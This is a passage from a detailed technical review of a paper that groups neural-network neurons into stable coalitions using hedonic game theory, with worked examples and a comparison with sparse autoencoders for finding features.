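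Low scores for k-means make sense if neurons that are active on the same inputs tend to duplicate one another. But OCA also selects neurons that are active together, and its scores are positive. OCA's penalty for similar output directions could explain the difference if many of the neurons k-means groups together also write in similar directions.

Ratio synergy can grow with group size, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as independent of size and treat values near 1 as a sign of strong cooperation. Suppose a group of m neurons must all be present to earn one point. Every separate effect is 1 and so is every pairwise interaction, which gives a ratio of m(m − 1)/m, or m − 1. The ratio is therefore 1 for a group of two neurons and 27 for a group of 28. The average of 0.85 for PAS would be high for a pair but very low for a coalition of average size.

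The two synergy measures also conflict. In a typical k-means cluster, the pairwise average is negative and the ratio is positive, which is possible only if the members' separate effects add up to a negative number. In a typical PAS coalition, both measures are positive, so the separate effects must add up to a positive number. But the two methods divide up nearly the same neurons, and grouping them differently doesn't change the total of their separate effects. The published averages therefore can't describe typical groups for both methods.

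### Alignment and prediction

An alignment of 0.6 means a coalition's average activation correlates at nearly 0.8 with some known search statistic. Picking the best match from a list of statistics inflates every method's score, but random groups score only 0.04 to 0.07, so the inflation is small.

Averaging favours groups whose members rise and fall together. If one neuron's activation is x and another's is −x, their average is always zero, even though later layers can use either. OCA selects for correlated activity directly. PAS can too, because its approximation multiplies the two neurons' changes, and the average product is largest when the changes are large on the same inputs. High alignment therefore shows that the members carry a common signal, but not that they are synergistic, since duplicates would also score well.

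K-means also groups neurons with similar activity, so its scores of only 0.10 to 0.14 are surprising. This may be because the clustering compares raw activations instead of their variation around the mean. Spherical k-means, the version used in this study, treats two neurons with activations of 10, 11, 10 and 10, 10, 11 on three inputs as almost identical, although their correlation is −0.5. If this is the cause, k-means on centred activations would be a much stronger baseline.

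Chowdhury and colleagues write that the coalitions track query coverage, word rarity and BM25 (a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with the query). They don't report how many coalitions match each one. The average alignment would be the same if hundreds of coalitions all tracked one statistic instead of different ones, but the coalitions would reveal far fewer features.

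In the prediction test, the PAS coalitions explain 42–47% of the variation in the target, roughly two to three times as much as the clusters do, so the coalition averages preserve more of the relevant information. The test did not include a regression on single neurons, such as the 500 most informative ones. If these predicted the target equally well, grouping would have added nothing to the prediction.

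### Handwritten digits

The ICLR version adds an experiment that Chowdhury and colleagues did not include in September 2025. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it classified 98.8% of the test images correctly. The network turns each image into a 256-entry hidden vector, which four gated MLPs then update.

The players are the entries of this vector. They are much less plausible as meaningful units than the neurons inside the MLPs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about those neurons. There was also no fine-tuning to undo, and the paper doesn't explain what replaces an ablated entry.

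In other ways this is a better test of the method. All five kinds of group have about eight members, and the results cover all the coalitions in the three middle layers. Sampling is also much less of a problem. Each round samples 8,000 coalitions, so an entry has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once with its best partner, compared with about 1.4% in the language models.

| | Random | K-means | Hierarchical | OCA | PAS |
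|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when one group is removed (percentage points) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Pairwise synergy | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Ratio synergy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Digit purity | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The accuracy results allow a firmer conclusion than those for the language models. Every method divides the same 256 entries, so the losses from removing entries one at a time have the same total for every method. With about 31 PAS coalitions per layer, the losses from removing whole coalitions add up to about 28 percentage points, compared with about 6 for random groups. Joint losses are therefore much larger relative to single-entry losses in PAS coalitions than in random groups. Redundancy would produce this pattern, although the same coalitions have the highest synergy scores.

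The two results are compatible because they use different payoffs. Synergy was measured on a score read directly after one layer, while accuracy depends on the network's final choice of digit. Using accuracy as the payoff can itself create redundancy, because a network that favors "7" by a wide margin can lose one or two of the entries that support it, but not all of them, without changing its answer.

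Chowdhury and colleagues measured digit purity by taking the 128 images on which a group's average activation was highest and calculating the share that showed the most common digit. PAS coalitions had a purity of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for hierarchical clusters and about 0.14 expected for images drawn at random.

They also ran PAS on two control networks, one untrained and one trained on images with shuffled labels. In the third layer, PAS coalitions had a purity of 0.88 in the normal network, 0.20 in the untrained network and 0.23 in the shuffled-label network. The method therefore doesn't produce digit-specific groups from arbitrary activations. This is the best control in the paper, and the language-model experiments have no comparable one.

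Purity is less suitable for finding features smaller than a whole digit. Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate four coalitions. One responds to the round loop in 0 and 8, another to the top bar of 3 and 7, another to a curve shared by 3, 5 and 6, and the last almost only to 7. A perfect loop detector that responded equally to 0 and 8 would have a purity of 0.5. Such a coalition would be very unusual, because the mean purity was 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so most of the coalitions probably respond to single digits instead of the shapes that make them up.

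A separate measure compares the top images with simple templates, such as a horizontal bar near the top or a loop in the centre. PAS coalitions in the third layer score 0.42, compared with 0.29 for hierarchical clusters and 0.17 in the untrained network. These scores support the idea that some coalitions respond to shapes, but a coalition that responded only to the digit 7 would also match a template, because digits have characteristic shapes. The paper describes the shapes as recognisable to humans, but no human raters took part.

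### Replications and related work

No independent replication or follow-up seems to have appeared by October 2026. In July 2026, ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, listed *Hedonic Neurons* as the only publication that year by Yair Zick, the game theorist among the paper's four authors.

The closest work since then studies attention heads and doesn't look for stable partitions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that disrupting the most synergistic heads did the most damage, but they measured synergy as the information that heads carry only jointly, not as an effect of ablation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* uses Harsanyi dividends to decide which heads to prune.

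Chowdhury and colleagues report that the fine-tuned rerankers, the lists of coalitions and the scripts for the clustering baselines are public. Someone replicating the work could use them to establish which coalitions the ablation results cover, and to measure the damage from removing their members one at a time.

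## When a coalition counts as a feature

Suppose other researchers repeated these experiments and got the same numbers. They would have groups of neurons that score well on several tests, but they would still need an argument for calling the groups features. Chowdhury and colleagues don't set one out in steps. Their case seems to rest on four premises:

1. Single neurons are the right players.
2. Training keeps neurons that are useful together, so we can treat them as if they preferred some partners to others.
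3. A stable partition picks out the groups that really work together.
4. Each of these groups stands for one recognisable thing.

The first premise has the most evidence behind it, and the third has almost none.

### Neurons or other directions

Neurons are the axes on which an MLP's nonlinear function acts, and Arora and colleagues show that this matters in practice. Ablating the roughly 200 neurons that reproduce Llama's preference for the right verb form removed nearly all of that preference, so the other MLP neurons could not substantially make up for the loss. For questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state, small sets of neurons handled separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

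These results show which neurons a task depends on, but the same neurons may have other functions in other tasks. Klindt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation. This transformation can mix every variable into every neuron, and some mixing is unavoidable if there are more variables than neurons.

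They also cite a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Participants had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time when the groups came from the original entries of the vectors, and 71% when the groups came from a sparse recoding. This is weak evidence about MLP neurons, though, because no nonlinear function acts on the entries of a word vector one by one.

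A coalition can cover a feature that several neurons share, but it is only a list of members, without weights or signs, so it can't distinguish features that involve the same neurons. Suppose one feature raises neurons P and Q together, and another raises P and lowers Q by the same amount. A later layer can read the first by adding the two activations and the second by subtracting them, but both features correspond to the single coalition {P,Q}. Chowdhury and colleagues use a coalition's average activation to interpret it, and here that average rises with the first feature and doesn't change with the second.

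### Preferences without choices

Game theory doesn't require players to have minds. Biologists apply it to bacteria, because variants with higher payoffs leave more copies. Chowdhury and colleagues extend this reasoning to neurons by analogy. A neuron's utility, in their analogy, represents how much its survival in training depends on its partners.

The trouble is that each bacterium has its own number of descendants, while gradient descent lowers one loss for the whole network. Take a single input, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output. Plain gradient descent changes neuron i's output column by

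−η × g_i × e

where η is the step size and g_i is the neuron's activation. Every neuron in the layer gets the same e. A neuron with an activation of 2 moves twice as far as one with an activation of 1, in the same direction. The other neurons do have an influence, because e depends on the layer's total output, so neurons can adapt to one another. But nothing in the formula stands for a neuron's own success. If weakening a neuron's best partnership lowers the loss, training will weaken it.

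When a neuron leaves a coalition in the game, nothing changes in the network, because the neuron adds its output to the same hidden vector whichever coalition the analyst puts it in.

Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, is the closest thing to a failure to survive. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned with the AdamW optimiser, in which weight decay is optional. If they switched it on, a neuron whose update didn't help would drift back towards its state before fine-tuning. Even then, whether an update helps depends on its effect on the shared loss.

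A control experiment on handwritten digits is relevant to the analogy. In the third layer, the coalitions found with PAS had a ratio synergy of 0.31 in the normal network, 0.05 in an untrained one and 0.06 in one trained on shuffled labels. The network trained on shuffled labels had almost as little synergy as the untrained one, so training alone doesn't produce cooperating groups. The task may also need some structure to learn. Or the network may never have fitted its shuffled labels, in which case there was little success to select for. The paper doesn't report how well it fitted them.

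The best reply may be to give up the second premise. We can treat "preferences" as shorthand for a rule that groups each neuron with the neurons it interacts with most strongly. We then don't have to justify the rule by appealing to survival, but it does have to be better than the alternatives.

### Stability or total synergy

In a chain of four neurons, A and B score 2, B and C score 3, C and D score 2, and all other pairs score 0. Each neuron's utility is its highest score with any other neuron in its coalition, and it prefers the smaller of two coalitions that give it equal utility.

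A's favourite is B, D's favourite is C, and B and C are each other's favourites. Top-cover therefore makes {B,C} the first coalition and leaves A and D on their own. The partition {A,B}, {C,D} has a higher total utility, but it isn't stable, because B and C would each raise their utility from 2 to 3 by leaving to form {B,C}.

| Partition | A | B | C | D | Total | Total after charging 0.5 per partner |
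|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {B,C}, {A}, {D} | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| {A,B}, {C,D} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| {A,B,C,D} | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

The last column subtracts 0.5 for each partner a neuron has, because otherwise the partition with the highest total would put all four neurons in one coalition. After the subtraction, {A,B}, {C,D} has the highest total of all fifteen partitions, but {B,C}, {A}, {D} is still the only stable one.

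(The published algorithm would produce a third answer. It samples only coalitions of two or more neurons, so once B and C have gone, the only sampled coalition left is {A,D}. It would output A and D as a pair although their score is zero. Some of the hundred or so pairs that Chowdhury and colleagues found in each layer could be leftovers like this.)

An analyst who wants to know which neurons belong together most firmly might reasonably prefer stability. B and C have the strongest interaction in the chain, but the partition with the higher total separates them to keep two weaker interactions. Under top-cover, two neurons that each have their highest score with the other stay together, whatever the scores among the other neurons are. Stability also needs only each neuron's ranking of coalitions, so nobody has to compare one player's satisfaction with another's. That is an advantage when the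 players are people, but pair scores for neurons are already on a common scale.

I think the case against it is stronger, and it rests on why {A,B}, {C,D} is unstable. Suppose that only pairs can form, that each pair earns its score, and that partners can split the earnings as they like. A could keep 0.4 of its pair's 2 points and give B 1.6, and D could do the same for C. B and C would then have 3.2 points in total, more than the 3 they could earn as a pair, so neither pair would break up. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) proves more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, every outcome in the core has the highest possible total if the members of a coalition can share its payoff. The conflict between stability and total synergy in the chain therefore comes from a rule that players can't compensate one another. Nothing in a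 neural network corresponds to that rule, because the neurons are all trained to reduce the same loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues themselves maximise a total when they match coalitions in one layer with those in the next. They use stability only within a layer, and their experiments can't show whether it helped, because all the clustering baselines grouped neurons by activation. No baseline used the same PAS scores with another grouping rule, such as repeatedly merging the two groups with the highest average score between them. The advantage of the PAS coalitions could therefore come entirely from the scores.

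Neither partition describes the chain well. The simplest network with these scores has three working pairs, each of which adds points to the score when both its members are intact: 2 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and 2 for C and D. The stable partition contains one of these pairs, and the partition with the higher total contains two. No partition contains all three, because B and C each belong to two pairs.

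### One neuron in several features

A partition of n neurons has at most n coalitions, so it can represent at most n features. In practice the number is much lower. Chowdhury and colleagues found only about 840 groups in a layer of LLaMA, including neurons left on their own. If the layer uses superposition, it has more features than neurons, so most features can't have their own coalition.

Three neurons are enough to show how this happens. They carry four features, only one of which is usually present at a time:

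| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Detector in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − 1) |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | ReLU(g₁ + g₃ − g₂ − 1) |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(g₂ + g₃ − g₁ − 1) |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ − 2) |

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the three activations. Each detector gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other three, so the next layer can tell all four apart. (If a and b occur together and their activations add up, the detector for d wrongly gives 2. The scheme works only if that is rare.)

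Every neuron belongs to three features. Any two of the groups {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} share a neuron, so a partition can contain only one of them.

The pair scores don't help to choose which. Suppose the four features are equally common, and the network's score is the share of them for which the right detector gives 1. The score is 1 with all three neurons intact, 1/4 with any two, and 0 with one or none. With the third neuron intact, every pair has the same interaction, 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 0 = 1/2. If the method puts all three neurons in one coalition, the coalition's average activation is 2/3 for each of a, b and c, and 1 for d.

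Chowdhury and colleagues study only what a low-rank update added, often for deliberately simple tasks, so the number of new features may be small. The limit on the number of coalitions would then be less of a problem, but features could still overlap, because two new features can share a neuron.

### Fractional and overlapping games

Chowdhury and colleagues propose extending the method with fractional hedonic games to let coalitions overlap. Despite the name, the games studied in *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) have partitions as outcomes, like other hedonic games, so a player can't split itself between coalitions. "Fractional" refers to the way a player averages its values over everyone in the coalition, itself included. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games*, a 2023 paper on a looser kind of stability, also defines its outcomes as partitions.

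In the three-neuron example, a neuron would get (1/2)/2 = 0.25 in a pair and (1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 0.33 in the group of three, so the only stable result is one coalition for all four features. The chain of four also gives the same result as before, with {B,C} together and A and D alone.

Fractional games do help with another problem. Additive games with no negative scores put everyone in one coalition. Aziz and colleagues give a six-player example that amounts to two triangles, with each player also linked to one player in the other triangle. Every link is worth 1. In an additive game, a player's links total 3 if everyone is together and 2 in its own triangle, so the triangles merge. A fractional game divides these totals by the size of the coalition, giving 3/6 and 2/3, so the triangles stay apart.

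However, a stable partition may not exist. Aziz and colleagues construct a 40-player game with an empty core, even though its values are symmetric and all 0 or 1. They also prove that checking whether a given partition is stable is computationally hard. Typical games may be easier. They report that Weese and colleagues sampled 10 million games with symmetric values and found a stable partition in every one. Weese and colleagues also reportedly solved realistic games with about 1,000 players, usually within hours, though a layer of LLaMA has fourteen times as many players.

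Game theorists have a model in which coalitions overlap. In the games of Chalkiadakis and colleagues, each player has one unit of some resource, such as working time, and divides it among coalitions. A coalition is a list of the players' contributions, each between 0 and 1, and the value function assigns a payoff to every such list. In one of their examples, three players each have a weight of 2, and any team with a total weight of 3 can complete a task worth 1. The players can complete only one task if teams can't overlap, but they can complete two if the second player splits its weight equally between a team with the first player and a team with the third.

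This fits polysemantic neurons better, but it assumes that players divide a limited resource, such as working time, among their coalitions. Neuron 1 in the three-neuron example is fully active for whichever of a, b and d is present. In the chain, all three pairs can work at once, for a total of 7. If B and C had to divide a unit of effort between their partners, and a pair earned its score times the smaller of its members' contributions, the best possible total would be 4, from {A,B} and {C,D}, which don't overlap. Chalkiadakis and colleagues mention limiting the number of coalitions a player can join in full, which suits neurons better, but they don't develop the idea.

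Stability is also harder to define when coalitions overlap, because a player can quit one and stay in another. In another of their examples, a company earns 8 from one joint project and 7 from a second, and it could leave the first to earn 10 alone. If its partners then drop it from the second project, it ends up with 10, less than the 15 it had before. If they keep it on, it gets 17. The original arrangement is therefore stable only if the partners would drop a company that leaves. Among people, how partners would react is a matter of trust or contracts, but the question has no obvious meaning for neurons, since ordinary ablation removes a neuron from all its features at once.

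Computation is another obstacle. In a second paper, *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2014) find stable outcomes efficiently when the graph of who can work with whom is close to a tree. Their method's running time grows with Wᵏ, where W is the largest number of units a player can divide and k is the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. If any two neurons in a layer may interact, k is one less than the number of neurons. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, Wᵏ is 2¹⁴³³⁵ even when W is only 2.

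A simpler remedy would be to run a separate hedonic game for each kind of input, so that a neuron could join a different coalition in each. On inputs with feature a, neurons 1 and 2 have an interaction of 1 with each other and 0 with neuron 3, so a stable partition groups only those two. Four games would recover all four groups. But the analyst would have to sort the inputs by feature first, which requires already knowing the features the method is meant to find.

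### What one group has to show

A coalition that passes every test so far might still represent no particular feature, or two at once, and high alignment doesn't rule out the second case. If half of a coalition's neurons follow query coverage and the other half follow an unrelated property that varies just as much, the coalition's average has a squared correlation of 0.5 with each. The published averages for PAS coalitions are between 0.55 and 0.67, so these coalitions could still contain a sizeable second feature. An analyst could look for one by splitting each coalition in two and checking whether the halves match different statistics.

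Many of the search statistics are also correlated. A document that contains more of the query's words usually has higher query coverage and a higher BM25 score, so a coalition that correlates with one will also correlate with the other. Controlled pairs of inputs can separate them. Arora and colleagues used sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". For query coverage, one could replace a single matching word in a document and add a second copy of another matching word, so that coverage falls while the number of matches stays the same.

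That would show what the coalition responds to. To show that the model uses the coalition, one could run the model on the original document but give the coalition's neurons the activations they had on the edited one. If the coalition represents coverage, the model's output should change as if the word were missing. Doing the same with random neurons, or with neurons that track document length, should have a much smaller effect.

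The digit coalitions have a similar gap. Chowdhury and colleagues list 0, 6, 8 and 9 as digits with a central loop, but the images that most activate their loop coalition are overwhelmingly 0s and 8s. The coalition may respond only to large or well-centred loops, or it may respond to 0s and 8s for some other reason. Testing it on an 8 with part of the loop erased, or on a loop by itself, would help show which explanation is right.

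### Are there discrete features to find?

All of this assumes that a network has separate features. Plenty of evidence supports a modest version of that claim, that networks store many properties of their inputs as directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis adds that everything a network computes breaks down into such features, and that a person could understand each one in isolation. The coalition argument comes close to assuming the strong version, because a partition puts every neuron in some group and the fourth premise gives every group a meaning.

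We have good reasons to doubt the strong version. Some quantities matter to a computation but make sense only to someone who knows the procedure, like the 1 we carry when we add 27 and 35. Some knowledge, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit, may not be stored anywhere in particular. A calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but no part of it represents the rule that order doesn't matter. There may also be no right number of features. A network that recognises buses and lorries could have a feature for each, one for large vehicles, or all three. In the coalition method, the number of groups depends partly on how many favourite partners each neuron may have. Chowdhury and colleagues allow three, but nothing about the network makes three more correct than two or ten.

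Klindt and colleagues offer the most developed reply. In their theory, a set of underlying variables generates the data, and the network turns the data into activations. Both steps are nonlinear, but they argue that the two together are linear if the network solves its task optimally, the task depends on all the variables, and the combined mapping is invertible. As an illustration, they show that adding a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball comes close to its activations for a picture of both. The effect was statistically significant over ten examples, and adding the raw pixels didn't produce it. But the theory assumes that a definite set of variables underlies the data, so it can't show that such a set exists. They call this assumption somewhat controversial and compare it to believing in an ideal Platonic reality, though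 they think it is enough if the variables can be extracted from the data.

The neurons that map a city to its state are good evidence that some steps in a computation are discrete, even if the rest of the network is not. A method for finding coalitions could call a group a feature only if it passes tests like the ones above, and leave the other groups unnamed.

The strong hypothesis may even be a worse guide for coalitions than for other methods, because interaction scores don't depend on whether anyone can describe what a group does. A group of neurons that computed something like a carried digit could have high synergy but match none of the search statistics. The alignment test would count the group as a failure, even though it was part of how the model worked.

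## Coalitions compared with sparse autoencoders

Most researchers who look for features in language models train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of grouping neurons. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that SAEs do not capture nonlinear dependence, which coalitions can, and they call the two approaches complementary. They had no direct evidence for the comparison because they did not run an SAE. Their only baselines were random groups and two kinds of clusters.

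### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write them like this, with x for the activation vector:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f is often a ReLU. Each entry of z is a latent, which is a candidate feature. The corresponding column of W_dec is the direction the latent represents. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by the value of its latent. The vector x can hold the activations of a layer's neurons, but most recent studies use the hidden vector passed between layers.

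Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

An SAE can undo the superposition in the earlier pentagon of five features, where a feature at strength 1 also gives a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. If every latent multiplies its reading by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45, the ReLU leaves 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest. If two neighbouring features are present at once, each gives 1.45 instead of 1, so the scheme depends on features being rare. Klindt and colleagues justify SAEs with compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of when a few measurements are enough to recover a sparse signal. They also point out that sparse codes predate language models. In 2012,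 Murphy and colleagues recoded word vectors as sparse codes and raised precision on a test of human interpretability from 46% to 92%.

The main variants differ in how they keep the number of active latents low:

- ReLU SAEs use the penalty above.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more than others.
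- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

To label a latent, researchers usually show a language model texts that activate it and ask for a description. They then test whether the description predicts which new texts will activate the latent. This automated test is part of SAEBench, which *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard benchmark for SAEs. Other SAEBench tests measure how well a single latent detects a known concept, and whether changing a few latents alters one attribute without affecting others.

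A transcoder, like an SAE, has a wide layer of mostly inactive latents, but it reads the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Because it approximates what a whole layer of neurons computes, rather than describing the activations at one point, it is closer to the aim of finding neurons that work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to follow chains of features through a language model.

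### Two features that share a neuron

Suppose a layer has three neurons and represents two features. Feature a gives the activations (1, 1, 0) and feature b gives (0, 1, 1), so both use neuron 2. Most inputs contain neither feature, and none contains both. The next layer detects a with ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 1) and b with ReLU(g₂ + g₃ − 1).

An SAE with two latents can learn the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). Its encoder needs only neurons 1 and 3, because each belongs to just one feature. Feature a sets the first latent to 1.41 and the second to 0, and feature b does the reverse. The sparsity term makes the reconstruction slightly too small. With λ = 0.2 and no bias terms, the best value for the active latent is 1.31, so the SAE reconstructs each activation of 1 as 0.93.

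Let v be the average output of the correct detector on inputs that contain a feature, with the two features equally common. The value of v is 1 with all three neurons intact, 1/2 with only neurons 1 and 2 or only neurons 2 and 3 intact, and 0 otherwise. Neuron 2 has an interaction of 1/2 with each of the others, and the interaction between neurons 1 and 3 is 0. If neuron 2 is allowed two partners, all three neurons form one coalition, whose average activation is 2/3 for either feature. If it is allowed only one, a tie-breaking rule produces either {1,2} and {3} or {2,3} and {1}.

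The SAE does better here, but only the game depends on the next layer. Suppose the next layer detected a with neuron 1 alone and b with neuron 3 alone. The activations would be the same, so the SAE would return the same two latents, including their shared use of neuron 2. In the game, neuron 2 would have zero value and no pair of neurons would interact. A feature has to be something that the network both represents and uses, and the game adds evidence about use to the SAE's evidence about representation.

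### The methods side by side

| | SAE | Hedonic coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A direction, with a weight for each entry of the activation vector | A set of neurons, without weights |
| Can two units share neurons? | Yes | No |
| Units per layer | Chosen by the analyst, often 16,000 to 131,000 | About 840 in a layer of LLaMA, including single neurons |
| What the method optimises | Accurate reconstruction with few active latents | Each neuron's scores with its best partners |
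| Value on each input | The latent's activation | None built in; Chowdhury and colleagues use the members' average |
| Task and scalar score | Not needed | PAS needs both; OCA uses only weights and activations |
| Reported computation | About 12 GPU-hours | About 6 GPU-hours with OCA, 19 with PAS |
| Steering | Add the latent's direction to the activations | No established method |

The two methods require similar amounts of computation, although they do different jobs. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, while Chowdhury and colleagues grouped neurons in models they had already fine-tuned. Both used the same type of graphics processor. An SAE trained on general text can serve many tasks, whereas PAS scores apply only to the task used to compute them.

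Steering means changing activations to change what a model does. A latent's direction specifies how much to raise or lower each entry of the activation vector, while a coalition specifies only which neurons to change, so the analyst has to choose the amounts. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest editing models one coalition at a time, but the only intervention they tested was undoing the fine-tuning of a coalition's neurons.

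### SAE features as players

The claim that SAEs overlook nonlinear dependence is true of the decoder, where a latent adds the same vector regardless of which other latents are active. But later layers process the sum of these vectors nonlinearly, so two latents can still interact in their effect on the model's output. We can measure this interaction by treating the latents as players in a cooperative game.

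Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did so in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the sixteen most active latents at one layer and one token. They removed random subsets of these latents' contributions from the hidden vector, left everything else in the vector as it was, and measured the model's preference for the right answer. They then fitted an additive model, which gives each latent a fixed effect, and calculated the share of the variation that it couldn't explain:

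residual = (variance left after the best additive fit) / (total variance)

In the four-neuron network v = AND(A,B) + OR(C,D), the best additive fit gives each neuron half a point. The variance over all sixteen coalitions is 0.375, and the fit leaves 0.125, or one third, unexplained. Adding a term for each pair of neurons reduces the unexplained variance to zero.

The residuals for SAE latents were much smaller, with medians between 1.5% and 8.2% across six tasks in each of the three models. The additive ranking of new coalitions was already very good, with an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Adding pair terms improved the ranking in all eighteen cases and raised the average correlation to 0.996.

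These figures come from layers in the second half of each model. Residuals were usually larger in earlier layers. On a copying task in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24, partly because more nonlinear computation follows an early layer. If everything after the chosen layer were linear, the residual would be zero, just as a linear readout removes every interaction between neurons.

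To test whether the SAE's choice of directions mattered, Ma and colleagues mixed the sixteen contributions into sixteen new ones with the same total. The original latents had a lower residual in all eighteen comparisons. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral (2.2% versus 12.0%) and negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (6.5% versus 6.6%). So SAE directions tend to have more independent effects than arbitrary directions in the same space. Ma and colleagues didn't run the test on neurons, so whether neurons interact more than latents do is unknown.

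Interactions were much stronger when directions were added to steer a model than when existing ones were removed. One experiment tested 1,024 combinations of sixteen published steering directions for Llama-3.1-8B, each at a different layer, on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and pair terms reduced this to 39%. Some of the interaction may come from using accuracy as the payoff, because an answer is either right or wrong. Even so, someone who tested each direction separately would often misjudge which combination works best. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.59 without pair terms and 0.78 with them.

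*MinShap* (2026) also defines a game over latents and measures what each latent adds to a set of others. It sets the latents outside the set to zero and passes the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model, so even the full coalition is scored on an imperfect copy of the original vector. Ma and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the removed latents from the original vector. *MinShap* assumes that a latent that adds nothing to one set will add almost nothing to any larger set. Neuron A in AND(A,B) violates this assumption, because it adds nothing alone but a full point once B is present. Small residuals in later layers make the assumption plausible there, but it looks unsafe for combinations of steering directions.

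Interactions can also be built into the SAE itself. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the decoder extra terms for products of latents, so that two latents can together add something that neither adds alone. In GPT-2 small, the interactions it learned did not simply reflect how often latents occurred together. However, these interactions describe how latents combine to reconstruct an activation, not how they combine to affect the model's output.

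SAEs can therefore accommodate nonlinear dependence, but the standard training objective doesn't optimize for it. If an SAE works well, little interaction should remain between its latents, because each latent already groups neurons that act together. The coalition method, by contrast, needs players that interact strongly enough to be sorted into groups.

### Would another SAE find the same features?

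In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's latents had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either almost every run or almost none.

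The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often, and their automatic descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features, to allow for their lower activity, did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. But the unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to have divided this shared region along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and built a more stable SAE from the ones that recurred, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

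Features also depend on how much data the SAE is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference in reconstruction and on several other tests. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features at 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the reference, compared with 29% at 50 million. In one of the looser matches, a feature that responded to medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. Good performance on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the individual features are reproducible.

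With more latents, an SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones. A latent can also fail to respond to some of the inputs it seems to represent, which is called feature absorption. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for animals and (0, 1) for dogs, so a text about cats gives (1, 0) and a text about dogs gives (1, 1). If the latents have these two directions, the dog text activates both, and the penalty is 2λ. If they have the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) instead, the SAE can reconstruct both texts equally well, but the dog text activates only the second latent, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The first latent then seems to detect animals but doesn't respond to dogs. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not consistently reduce absorption.

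Coalitions have had much less scrutiny, and Chowdhury and colleagues report no equivalent of the 75% figure. The number of partners allowed per neuron is similar to dictionary size because it affects how finely the method divides a layer.

### Do SAEs find real features?

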